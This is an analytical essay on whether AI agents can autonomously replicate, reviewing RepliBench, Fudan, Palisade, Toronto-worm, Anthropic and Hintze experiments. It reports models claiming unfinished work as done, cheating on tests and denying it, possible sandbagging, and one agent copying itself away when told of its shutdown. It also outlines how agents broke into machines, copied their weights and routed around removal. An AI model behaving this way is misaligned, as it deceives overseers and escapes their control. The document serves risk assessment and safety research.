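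Evaluators also tell the agent what to do in each component task. Outside a test, the agent has to decide for itself when to rent a second server or give up on a cloud company, which routes to try, and how to divide its money and time between them. An agent could be excellent at every RepliBench task but poor at deciding which one to do next.

Agents with identical component scores could differ by a factor of about 3,000 in their chance of completing the whole task. Suppose replication had four stages, one for each of RepliBench's domains, and an agent succeeded at each stage 6.7% of the time, just enough for a pass@10 of 50%. With one attempt at each stage, it would get through all four about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each stage, and the ability to recognise success each time, its chance would be 0.5⁴, or one in sixteen.

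The same problem shows up in tests unrelated to replication. The AI Security Institute tested models on designing plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering. The models could fetch the sequences they needed from online databases but struggled with the whole design, for example by joining the sequences in the wrong order.

RepliBench is the study that Uuk and colleagues counted as weak evidence against autonomous replication. They judged it reasonable as a measure of the ability it claims to test, but advised caution about how much of that ability it covers and whether its results would hold outside the test. Treating it as weak evidence against replication was fair for the models of April 2025, which fell short on several components. As those failures disappear, the evidence against replication weakens, but even high scores can't be strong evidence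 for it.

Component tests can also make replication look harder than it is, because an agent may find a way around a step it can't perform. The AI Security Institute allowed for this in April 2025 when it wrote that replication could soon emerge through improvements in the remaining skills or with human assistance.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

Weak elicitation lowers scores. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance by improving its harness and instructions or by training it further. The AI Security Institute found that two weeks of work on the harness raised a model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the best harness needed about 13% of the text budget that an unimproved one did. The institute often can't fine-tune the models it tests and doesn't always build a special harness for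 them, so it says it may be underestimating what they can do. Someone who had stolen the weights, or downloaded an open-weight model, could spend months on elicitation.

Refusals also lower scores, and they aren't always explicit. On RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing. Others noticed that their environment was simulated and declined to continue, or left out parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. The AI Security Institute also saw models submit incomplete work or stop early despite instructions not to. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a model is unable or unwilling to do something. In 2023, METR's overseers could edit refusals out of a run because the model stated them openly, but this doesn't work when a model silently skips a step.

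A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models can do this when told to. To see whether they also do it unprompted, the AI Security Institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. This is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor relies largely on what models write, so it would miss a model that kept such reasoning out of its text.

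Simplified settings tend to make agents look more capable than they would be in the real world. RepliBench uses imitation cloud companies and payment services where it can, and runs everything in a sealed environment. Real companies change their websites, flag odd payments and have staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and a real agent would have to get through several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The AI Security Institute judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, despite their progress on its tasks.

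Cheating can also raise scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute checked five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. These were not replication tasks, so the finding doesn't show that any RepliBench score is false, but it does mean that evaluators should read how an agent passed before they credit it with the skill. An agent that passes a test in an unintended way hasn't shown that it can do the task, though it has arguably shown some of the adaptation that ARA requires.

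These errors weaken different conclusions, so they don't cancel out. Weak elicitation and refusals matter most when someone uses a low score to argue that a model is safe, while simplified settings and cheating matter most when someone uses a high score to argue that a model could replicate. If a strongly elicited model tried its best in an easy setting and still scored low, that would be good evidence of inability. The 2023 pilot used easy tasks and overrode refusals, but its harnesses were basic and it didn't fine-tune the models.

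More realistic tests would make high scores easier to interpret, but Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to closely match real-world conditions when testing the most dangerous abilities. A fully realistic test of replication would mean releasing an agent on the open internet and waiting to see whether anyone could remove its copies.

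## Can current systems complete the whole chain?

Researchers have run end-to-end tests in closed environments, and since late 2024 agents have passed several of them. In the early tests, an agent copied itself on a machine it already controlled. By May 2026, agents were breaking into another machine before copying themselves there, and one series of copies repeated this across four machines. None of these agents had to earn money, pass an identity check or survive someone's attempts to remove them, so none of the tests covers the full 2023 definition of ARA.

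### Copying on a machine the agent already controls

The first of these results came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two agents to replicate themselves "as a running instance on the local device" and gave each ten trials. An agent built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B made a working copy in nine trials, and one built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in five. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals of about 60% to 98% for the Qwen agent and about 24% to 76% for the Llama agent.

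A trial counted as a success if a second model and harness were running separately from the originals at the end. The "local device" was the computer the agent was already running on, a server with eight GPUs and enough room for two copies. In an earlier run, an agent had copied itself between two machines on a local network, but the researchers moved to a single isolated machine for safety. The weights, the harness and the scripts for starting them were in one folder. The agent had to look through it, work out what each part did, start a second set and deal with any problems. The harness helped by making the model list, at every step, what it still didn't know and what it would do next.

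Some problems took several rounds to solve. In one trial, the agent needed to check that a port (a numbered channel through which a program receives messages) was free, but the machine had none of the three usual tools for this. The agent wrote its own program and spent about seven rounds fixing errors in it. Checking another port later took only two rounds. In three failed trials, the Llama agent never worked out how to make a copy, in some cases because it missed that the copy needed a running model. In another failed trial, an agent tried to resolve a suspected conflict between two programs over a port by shutting down the one that was running its own model.

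The "red line" in the title is a limit that several international statements say AI should not cross. Critics thought Pan and colleagues had set it too low, since computer viruses also copy themselves and these agents started with the weights, the computer, the permissions and the start scripts. The news site BGR pointed out that the models were following instructions, so the result has no bearing on whether an AI would copy itself unprompted. The comparison with viruses is a little unfair, since these agents could write a replacement for a missing tool and a virus couldn't, but the critics were right that the agents skipped most of what makes ARA hard. Pan and colleagues left earning revenue and renting GPUs to future work. They defended their task by saying it was about as complex as the ones OpenAI and Google had used to conclude that their own models posed little risk.

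The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), was a better test. Each agent had to copy itself into a separate container with its own GPU. To get the container, the agent had to complete a login procedure modelled on Google's cloud service, using a key given in the prompt. It then had to transfer the files, install the software, and start the model and then the harness. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of software to install. Finally, a tester sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded.

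Of the 32 models tested, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-32B and the much larger Mistral-Large-2411 each succeeded in seven. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a fairly good home computer, succeeded in three.

In earlier tests by METR, DeepMind and OpenAI, agents installed a model other than their own. Pan and colleagues argue that their task is more serious because a copy of the whole agent, unlike a bare model, could go on to replicate itself. That's a fair distinction, but a copy's reply to a greeting doesn't show that it can replicate. In the 2024 experiments, they also told each agent to pass the instruction to replicate on to its copy. Both models did this at least once, but Pan and colleagues gave no success rate.

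They also tried Qwen2.5-72B on harder targets. One lacked basic software, another had other programs using the ports the agent needed, and a third had too little disk space. The agent got past each obstacle by installing the software, shutting down the programs, and deleting files on the target to make room. This is a kind of adaptation, though nobody was defending those files or programs, and on a machine in ordinary use, deleting files or shutting down programs might have prompted someone to investigate.

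In another scenario, the agent received a file announcing that its developers would permanently shut down the old system during an upgrade. Its instructions were to analyse the file, keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes. The agent copied itself to another machine, which Pan and colleagues describe as self-exfiltration without explicit instructions. The instructions didn't mention copying, but they asked for an outcome that copying would achieve, so the result is weak evidence about the agent's propensity to copy itself.

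### Noticing that more copies don't help

The Fudan agents mostly faced obstacles that stayed the same while they worked on them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5, February 2026) includes a test with a recurring obstacle. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work, and was told to keep that service available. An automated process repeatedly removed running instances of the service. The obvious response was to start more, but the process would remove those too. To escape, the agent had to create a new deployment (a set of instances that the cluster manages together) that the process wasn't targeting.

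The researchers tested 21 model variants. Eighteen of them launched extra instances in at least some trials, but only seven ever created a separate deployment that solved the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. Qwen2.5-72B, which had copied itself in nine of ten trials at Fudan, launched extra instances in 80% of trials but never moved to a new deployment. In one run, it set the number of instances to nine, and when the number fell, it set it to nine again.

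This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different harnesses and instructions. It suggests that an agent that is good at making copies when told to can still be bad at noticing when more copies won't help. The 2023 definition of ARA requires both abilities.

Some agents moved successfully but failed to detect that they had. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new deployment, but because the old one was still shrinking, it treated the move as a failure and created another. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the problem in only 20% of trials but started more surplus instances than any other model.

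Replication required less of the agents in this test than at Fudan. They already had permission to manage the cluster, and they started new instances from a stored image (a package containing a program and the software it needs). They didn't have to find or transfer any weights. For Claude and Gemini, whose weights stay on their developers' servers, a new instance can only have been a new copy of the harness. The test is therefore more informative about adaptation than about replication. All the models tested date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

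### Breaking in before copying

In Palisade's experiments, published in May 2026 as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents had to gain access to the target themselves. Each run used a GPU server with two containers connected by an isolated network. The agent ran in one container, and the other ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted a single weakness of a type common in real software. The agent's prompt included the target's address but no description of the weakness.

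For the open-weight models, Palisade split the work between two agents. The first broke in and found login details for the target, then started the second to copy the model and harness across. The researchers did this because a single agent might have run out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) before finishing. Across the whole project, they ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt. Some versions presented the job as a hacking competition, a security test or safety research, and some told the copying agent more about what to copy.

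A run counted as a successful replication if the copied model answered requests on the target, whether or not the copy could attack another machine. Palisade tested that ability separately. The counts below show how many runs reached each of the eight milestones, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task. Starting the copying agent was not a milestone, but it turned out to matter a great deal.

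| Stage | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 48 | 31 | 25 |
| 1. Found the web application | 45 | 48 | 30 | 25 |
| 2. Got login details | 34 | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| 3. Logged in to the target | 31 | 28 | 26 | 9 |
| 4. Got full control of it | 30 | 28 | 25 | 9 |
| Started the copying agent | 15 | 27 | 10 | not reported |
| 5. Found the model files | 12 | 27 | 7 | 0 |
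| 6. Copied the weights | 9 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
| 7. Started the model | 9 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 8. Copy answered requests | 9 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Success rate | 19% | 33% | 13% | 0% |

Qwen3.5-122B lost more runs at the handover between the two agents than at any other point. It gained full control of the target 30 times, but started a copying agent in only half of those runs, and the copying agent found the model files in only 12. This is odd, because the agent had already done what most people would find hardest. Palisade reports that runs that failed after the handover usually did so because the context filled up or the transfer took too long, not because the agent lacked the ability. This distinction matters less for an agent on its own, which would have to manage its own context. But a better harness could probably fix such problems, and Palisade had not tuned the harness or trained any of the models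 for this task, so the success rates likely understate what the same weights could do.

Qwen3.6-27B had almost no trouble with the handover, but it failed to get login details in 20 of its 48 runs and couldn't start the model in 11 of the 27 runs where it copied the weights. Fixing the handover would therefore help the other model a lot but make almost no difference to Qwen3.6-27B.

The 27-billion-parameter model's higher success rate doesn't establish that it is better than the 122-billion-parameter one, because the two used different harnesses and hardware and their confidence intervals overlap (about 22% to 47% for the smaller model and 10% to 33% for the larger). Qwen3.5-35B never succeeded in 25 runs, but its true success rate could be as high as 13%. Its successor, which has the same number of parameters, was clearly better at breaking in, gaining full control in 25 of 31 runs compared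 with 9 of 25. The best of the commercial models had a much higher success rate, but the commercial models were installing Qwen's weights instead of their own.

### Copies that make copies

To spread, a copy has to be able to do what the original did. Palisade first tested this in stages. The researchers saved the state of a target after a successful replication, started the copy from that saved state, and gave it a new target with a different weakness. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs against the second target (9%) and 6 of 94 against targets at the third stage (6%). If an agent had one attempt at each stage and the stages were independent, its chance of getting through all three would be

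0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. An agent that could recognise a failure and try again would do better, but the saved states hide how fragile the chain was, because every stage began with a copy that worked.

The more impressive demonstration used four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single prompt and left it alone. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each. Palisade then ended the experiment, with the last copy still working.

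This shows that an openly available model of modest size can repeat the cycle of breaking in and copying without help, but Palisade describes only one such run and gives no success rate for others like it. If each step had the 33% success rate from the container tests, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. Anthropic also found in October 2026 that models of under 30 billion parameters struggled with an entire sequence, so this run may not have been typical.

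The copies also did not have to search for targets, because the researchers had given every target a suitable GPU and a security weakness, and had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next target. Each copy made only one more, so the number of copies grew by about one an hour. Ladish's warning about a rogue AI on thousands of computers assumes that copies could find new machines by themselves and that each would infect several.

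### Planted weaknesses and absent defenders

Palisade made its targets easy to attack. They had none of the defences that companies commonly use, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection. Each application also stored login details for the computer it ran on, which real applications rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need several more steps. Futurism reported that O'Reilly, the security specialist, compared test environments like these to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian. He expected the outcome to be far less frightening in a company network with "even a medium level of monitoring". But he accepted that this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited a weakness to copy itself onto a new server.

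*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concedes most of this, but replies that hacking ability is improving anyway and that its main contribution is to show what an agent can do after it has broken in. That is a good argument for the experiment, but the success rates are still a poor guide to the real world. An agent has to break in before it can copy anything, so a defence that stops nine out of ten break-ins would cut a 33% success rate to about 3%.

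O'Reilly also thought that defenders would notice the transfers, because an agent would have to send about 100 GB over the network for every machine it hacked. The file for Qwen3.5-122B was about 119 GB. Palisade agrees that defenders could in principle detect this, but argues that it would be hard in practice because the agents didn't all transfer the weights the same way, people who run AI models routinely move files this large, and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. By a 2024 estimate that Palisade cites, the median company takes ten days to notice an intrusion.

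I think O'Reilly is right about ordinary office networks, but Palisade has a point about the places where a copy could run. A model of this size needs a large GPU, and people who own one are more likely than most to see large model files as normal. The ten-day figure is less convincing because it covers intrusions in general, including many that use few resources, while a copied model takes over a GPU that somebody is paying for and may want to use. The experiments can't settle this because they included no defenders.

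The supply of GPUs is a bigger problem for the agent than any of the planted weaknesses. Palisade suggests that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with a suitable GPU. Its agents never had to look for such machines. Guan and colleagues' worm did have to find its way around a network, but that was also a closed test environment.

Palisade's prompt also explicitly told the agents to break in, find the login details, and start a second agent, in that order. The model had to discover the weakness and work out how to move and run the weights, but it didn't have to come up with the overall plan. The Fudan agents had to do more of their own planning, for a much easier job. Palisade's agents would not have tried this unasked, but that doesn't matter here because Palisade set out to measure capability.

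Palisade's decision to exclude refusals makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target. Counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. The same change lowers Qwen3.6-27B's rate from 33% to 27%. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of capability, and Palisade could sometimes avoid them by presenting the task differently. But refusals are an obstacle for an unmodified model that spreads in a chain, because each new copy reads the prompt for itself and may refuse. At the third stage, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs, apparently because of one target's name. Only 6 of the 421 runs, or 1.4%, produced a working copy.

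### Why a weaker model can pass and a stronger one fail

In their October 2026 review of the evidence on loss of control, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies, but only two of them, the Fudan follow-up and RepliBench, for autonomous replication. Their search ended in August 2025, before Palisade's experiments and the cluster test with the shrinking service. They gave both studies the same quality marks, but counted the Fudan result as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and the RepliBench result as weak evidence that they can't.

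Qwen2.5-32B passed Fudan's test while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, fell short on RepliBench, because the two tests required different things. RepliBench covers many skills, so a model can do badly on it by lacking a few, such as passing identity checks or getting past the security around weights. Fudan's test required far fewer skills, but the agent had to use them in sequence and work with the results of its own mistakes, which RepliBench's separate tasks mostly don't require. A model could pass Fudan's test because the chain required nothing it was bad at.

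Both results can be right, because the agents of early 2025 could complete a short, easy chain but lacked several of the skills needed for a longer one. The review's overall verdict is "speculative" because its rule treats one weak result in favour and one weak result against as unresolved, not because nobody knows whether AI agents can copy themselves. If Palisade's study were rated the same as Fudan's, the count would be two to one in favour. The rule gives a verdict of "weakly plausible" when one direction is dominant, but doesn't specify how large a majority that takes.

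Palisade's test demands more of the agent than Fudan's, because the agent has to break into a computer first and its copies can repeat the whole process. But it adds few other parts of the chain. Uuk and colleagues noted that neither of the studies they assessed showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while it acquired resources, avoided detection and expanded its computing power. Palisade's agents did acquire a computer by hacking it, but the researchers had set it up as a target, and nobody was looking for the copies.

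## How small or specialised can a replicating system be?

The model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's experiment had 27 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026. Programs that contain no model have spread much further. The Morris worm got into thousands of Unix computers in 1988 by exploiting flaws in a few common programs and guessing weak passwords. Guan and colleagues recount that in 2017 WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage.

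These programs needed no intelligence to spread, but they couldn't change their methods. Each tried the same few weaknesses on every computer it reached, so it stopped spreading once owners had installed updates that fixed them. Owners are often slow to do this. An update fixing the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya used had been available for months before either worm appeared.

Giving a worm a longer list of attacks helps only up to a point. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, can try many of them automatically. But many weaknesses are mistakes specific to how one organisation set up its computers, such as a wrong permission or a logic error in a web application. Nobody can write the whole attack on these in advance because it depends on what the attacker finds along the way.

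### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested whether a language model could fill this gap. In a study published in June 2026, they released their worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. The machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, and each had at least one planted weakness. Some weaknesses were published flaws in particular software versions, and others were general mistakes, such as a default password. The worm started with no information about the network or its weaknesses.

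On average, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the share of machines controlled as 73.8%, apparently because it divides 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses found instead of by the 33 machines. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations.

The worm did this even though most of its attacks failed. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but a machine that resisted one copy would later face another, which approached the problem afresh. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be

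1 − 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.90.

A worm with those odds and a week to keep trying should have infected nearly every machine. It infected 70%, so the failures were probably concentrated on a few hard machines where retrying helped much less.

The copies were also not full replicas. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and to save hardware the researchers ran the model for all the copies on a shared pool of GPUs. The 20.4 copies were therefore copies of the harness only. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to install the model on a captured GPU machine and start a copy there. The worm could spread its harness and install its model, but the seven-day runs don't show it doing both together. It also faced no antivirus software or other active defence, and many machines on a real network would have no weakness that it could use.

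A model that fits on one GPU can still be large. Guan and colleagues used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB GPU. At 4 bits per parameter, that GPU has room for well over 100 billion parameters, so a "single-GPU" model could be several times larger than Palisade's.

### Missing information or missing judgement

Models of this size had done badly in earlier tests of hacking and replication. Guan and colleagues think this is mainly because they have less knowledge than larger models. They also think the small models' reasoning and decision-making are already good enough to be dangerous. If so, giving a small model reference material would help it more than improving its reasoning.

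The worm's failures give this some support. In 66% of them, the agent found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but wrote a faulty attack, for example with a misplaced quotation mark or the wrong setting for a tool. In another 25%, it identified the kind of weakness but couldn't find the exact component that had it. The agent was also about as good at spotting general mistakes (82.6%) as published flaws (80.3%). This is a little surprising because it could look up published flaws in a database but had to gather clues and form a hypothesis to find general mistakes.

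The best evidence comes from three machines whose weaknesses became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness retrieved public documents about the weaknesses, and the agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three weaknesses, the agent needed only one document and succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. The model clearly used facts it could not have learned in training. However, that document contained instructions for the attack, so the test shows that the model could apply somebody else's method to a particular machine, but not whether it could devise the method itself.

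This result also means that owners can no longer stop a worm of this kind by fixing the few flaws its author chose, and they may have only days to patch after a new flaw becomes public. Patching a machine in time still protects it, and the worm can't enter a machine that has no weakness it can use.

Besides supplying facts, the harness divided the attack into stages and checked that the agent had finished each one before letting it begin the next. Within each stage, it prompted the model separately for a plan, a criticism of the plan, an action and a summary. It also turned confusing output into plain advice. Guan and colleagues say that the simpler alternative, giving the model a single instruction and free use of the tools, fails quickly because the model loses track of its goal and acts too early.

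Remembering the goal and waiting until the right moment would usually count as judgement. The harness was designed so that the model never had to notice that it was getting nowhere. So the study supports the broader claim that a good harness can make up for much of what a small model lacks, in self-control as well as knowledge. The seven-day runs used the whole harness at once, so we can't tell from them how much each kind of help contributed.

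| Stage | Success rate | Main help from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the weakness | 82% | Simplified scan results and a database of known flaws |
| Take over the machine | 44% | Advice on techniques, but the model had to write the attack |
| Start a copy there | 88% | Ready-made tools for copying and installing |

The agent did worst at the stage where it had to write the most for itself. The stages aren't equally hard, so this comparison proves little by itself. But the researchers built the copying tools because the agent kept making errors when installing its own software, so their help clearly mattered at the copying stage.

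### Small models on cheap devices

Anthropic started with the hardware instead. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a replicator could run on badly secured household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They ran several separate experiments, and combining the results can easily suggest more than the experiments showed.

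In one test of installation, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* mentions Apple computers, a Google AI chip and a gaming PC among them. A conventional worm's author would have to prepare for each of these. This is an example of adaptation by a model that would take up only about 4.5 GB when compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

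Another experiment tested the whole sequence on eight simulated Android devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer struggled to join the steps together. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can also complete the sequence. In each trial the agent entered through a maintenance port that required no password, so it hardly had to break in. The researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

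GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that some critics therefore object that the experiment doesn't show self-replication. They are right if a replica has to include the model that did the work. Tom's Hardware adds that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would presumably have ended the spread.

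In a third experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma 4 26B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across all of them. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Each box held two layers and passed its result to the next box. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 13 GB, more than three times the memory of one box but less than 1 GB per box when split across 15.

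This arrangement is extremely slow. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. From this speed, Anthropic estimates that an agent using Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new device, and one using the 9-billion-parameter Qwen would need 28 to 51 hours. The hijacked network Kimwolf reached about two million devices at its peak. That many boxes could hold around 133,000 copies of Gemma, but together they would have only about as much computing power for running models as 40 H100s, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU.

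So none of the models that fit on the devices can complete the sequence. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as saying that the floor and the ceiling do not meet for now. The floor is the least capable model that can finish the job, and the ceiling is the largest model the hardware can hold.

Anthropic's study also partly tests the Toronto claim that small models mainly lack information. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), each Qwen agent left notes for the next one. The first generation succeeded in setting up a model 45% of the time, and later generations 61% to 84% of the time. The weights stayed the same, so the notes probably account for the improvement, which fits the claim.

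The researchers then let the small model request advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model. This didn't help, because the small model couldn't identify what it needed help with. That looks like a lack of judgement, since working out what you need to know is a large part of solving an unfamiliar problem. The Toronto harness avoided this difficulty by choosing the information itself. For example, when the agent met a database error, the harness added guidance about databases to the next prompt. The two studies suggest that a small model can use information it would not have looked for, provided somebody anticipates what it will need.

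### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon after. They measured the trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. According to Infobae, they describe the index as only a rough indicator.

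The forecast could be wrong in either direction. GLM-5.2 passed and the small models failed, so the ability needed lies somewhere between theirs. If it is well below GLM-5.2's, a small model could pass earlier than the trend predicts. A small model could also pass later, because the index doesn't measure replication, and a model that matches GLM-5.2's general score could still be worse at replicating. The forecast covers models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and one that large wouldn't fit on a single television box with 4 GB of memory. Passing the test would require no more skill at breaking in than GLM-5.2 needed.

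Adrian Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a model that does fit on such hardware, a compressed version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. He ran it on the cheap 4 GB computer that controls part of his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list and doesn't exist. This was one evening's trial of an older model much smaller than those in the forecast, so it is only weak evidence against the forecast. It does illustrate how far the models that fit easily on one cheap device may be from completing a long sequence of steps unaided. Saxton also quotes Anthropic's qualification: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

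### Replicators that train their offspring

Hintze studied replicators that are thousands of times smaller. Each one writes out a program that trains a new model, rather than copying its own weights. Hintze calls this program the replicator's genome.

His simplest example has about 1.2 million parameters and a genome 1,791 characters long. When the model receives a fixed phrase, it produces the genome one character at a time. A surrounding environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a program. The program creates an untrained model and trains it on the text of the genome until the model has more or less memorised the text. The box then gives the new model the same phrase, and the cycle repeats.

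In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 offspring had exact copies of their parent's genome, or 72% overall. If errors are equally likely at every character, this corresponds to about one error in every 5,400 characters. All the errors were fatal, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then added comments to the genome, which the model copies but the computer ignores. One copy changed the word "ever" in a comment to "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change. Further experiments showed that selection can improve such models and fit them to narrow niches.

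These models bear on the argument that adaptation requires general intelligence, because a population of them can adapt, as bacteria do, although none of them can recognise a problem or think of a solution. But adapting this way is wasteful, since an evolving population has to produce many broken offspring to find one that works, while an agent that notices a wrong setting can correct it in one step. Under the 2023 definition, the system also has to recognise that its strategy is failing, which none of these models can do. They also depend on the box to run their programs and supply their computing power, so they wouldn't survive on an ordinary network.

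Hintze concludes that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to reproduce in this way. The parent would have to generate an enormous amount of text to pass on everything it has learned, and training a model on another model's output can make the trained model worse. Hintze tried this kind of training with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ordinary language models. It took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the offspring learned the genome almost perfectly but only part of its parent's knowledge.

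That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because a large model can replicate by copying its weights file. Exact copies can't evolve, but later copies might still perform better than earlier ones. In Anthropic's study, the Qwen agents all had identical weights, but later generations did better because they inherited notes.

### Three claims, three different answers

The evidence is strongest for the claim that a general-purpose model below human level is enough. The Toronto model invented web addresses, made coding mistakes and repeated failed approaches unless the harness stopped it. A competent engineer would make these errors less often, yet the worm spread through most of the network. The result covers only breaking in and copying on an undefended network, and the model needed a great deal of help from the harness.

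Models with around 30 billion parameters have had mixed results. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model completed a chain when its prompt laid out the plan, but models of this size struggled in Anthropic's tests. A 9-billion-parameter model can install software on unfamiliar hardware but can't reliably do the other steps. The minimum size will probably keep falling as small models improve, so a model size that is too small today may be enough in a year.

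Whether a replicating system counts as specialised depends on whether one considers the whole system or only the model inside it. The Toronto worm's harness, tools and reference material all serve one purpose, but its model is an ordinary language model with no further training by the researchers. The model's breadth seems to have helped, because installing a copy went wrong in different ways on different operating systems, and no set of ready-made tools could have covered every case. When the tools failed, the model had to deal with problems such as missing permissions or incompatible software. A narrower model might manage this with the right training, but the Toronto and Anthropic experiments didn't test one. Hintze's tiny models are narrow, but they need an environment built for them.

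Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which conventional code handles routine operations and a model handles only the unexpected. The Toronto worm already partly works this way. The worm needs its model less often as the code handles more, but the remaining cases are the unusual ones, where a narrow model would probably be weakest.

### Who supplies the skill

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, described the Toronto worm as open-weight models plus "a well-designed harness". Computer security experts designed that harness. They decided where each stage should end, which mistakes to guard against and what advice to give the agent, learning much of this from its failures during development. The skill behind the worm may therefore have been theirs rather than the agent's, just as the skill behind WannaCry was its author's.

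Some of the skill clearly came from the model. The researchers supplied a general method for approaching any machine, and the model worked out how to attack each one. The agent was about as successful at using published flaws without standard attack toolkits as with them, so it wasn't simply choosing from ready-made attacks. The researchers also couldn't have written its attacks on the less standard weaknesses in advance without defeating the purpose of the experiment.

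This division hardly matters to the danger from a worm that is already spreading. Every copy carries the harness, so skilled people have to build it only once, and a person who obtained the finished worm wouldn't need their expertise. Guan and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they withheld the code and left important details out of the paper.

It matters much more for an AI that tries to replicate on its own initiative. Such an agent would start with whatever harness its developer had given it, probably one for office work or programming, and would have to build anything else it needed. The Toronto results show that experts can build a replicating system around a small model. They provide little evidence about whether the model could build one itself, although the agent did sometimes rewrite parts of its own code.

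Hintze came closer to testing this when he asked 34 models to write a genome for his box. The prompt explained what the box does, but each model had to write the program that would train the offspring. Five of the nine leading models wrote a genome whose offspring could reproduce in turn. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B also succeeded, out of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models he ran locally in compressed form succeeded, and the largest had 30 billion parameters.

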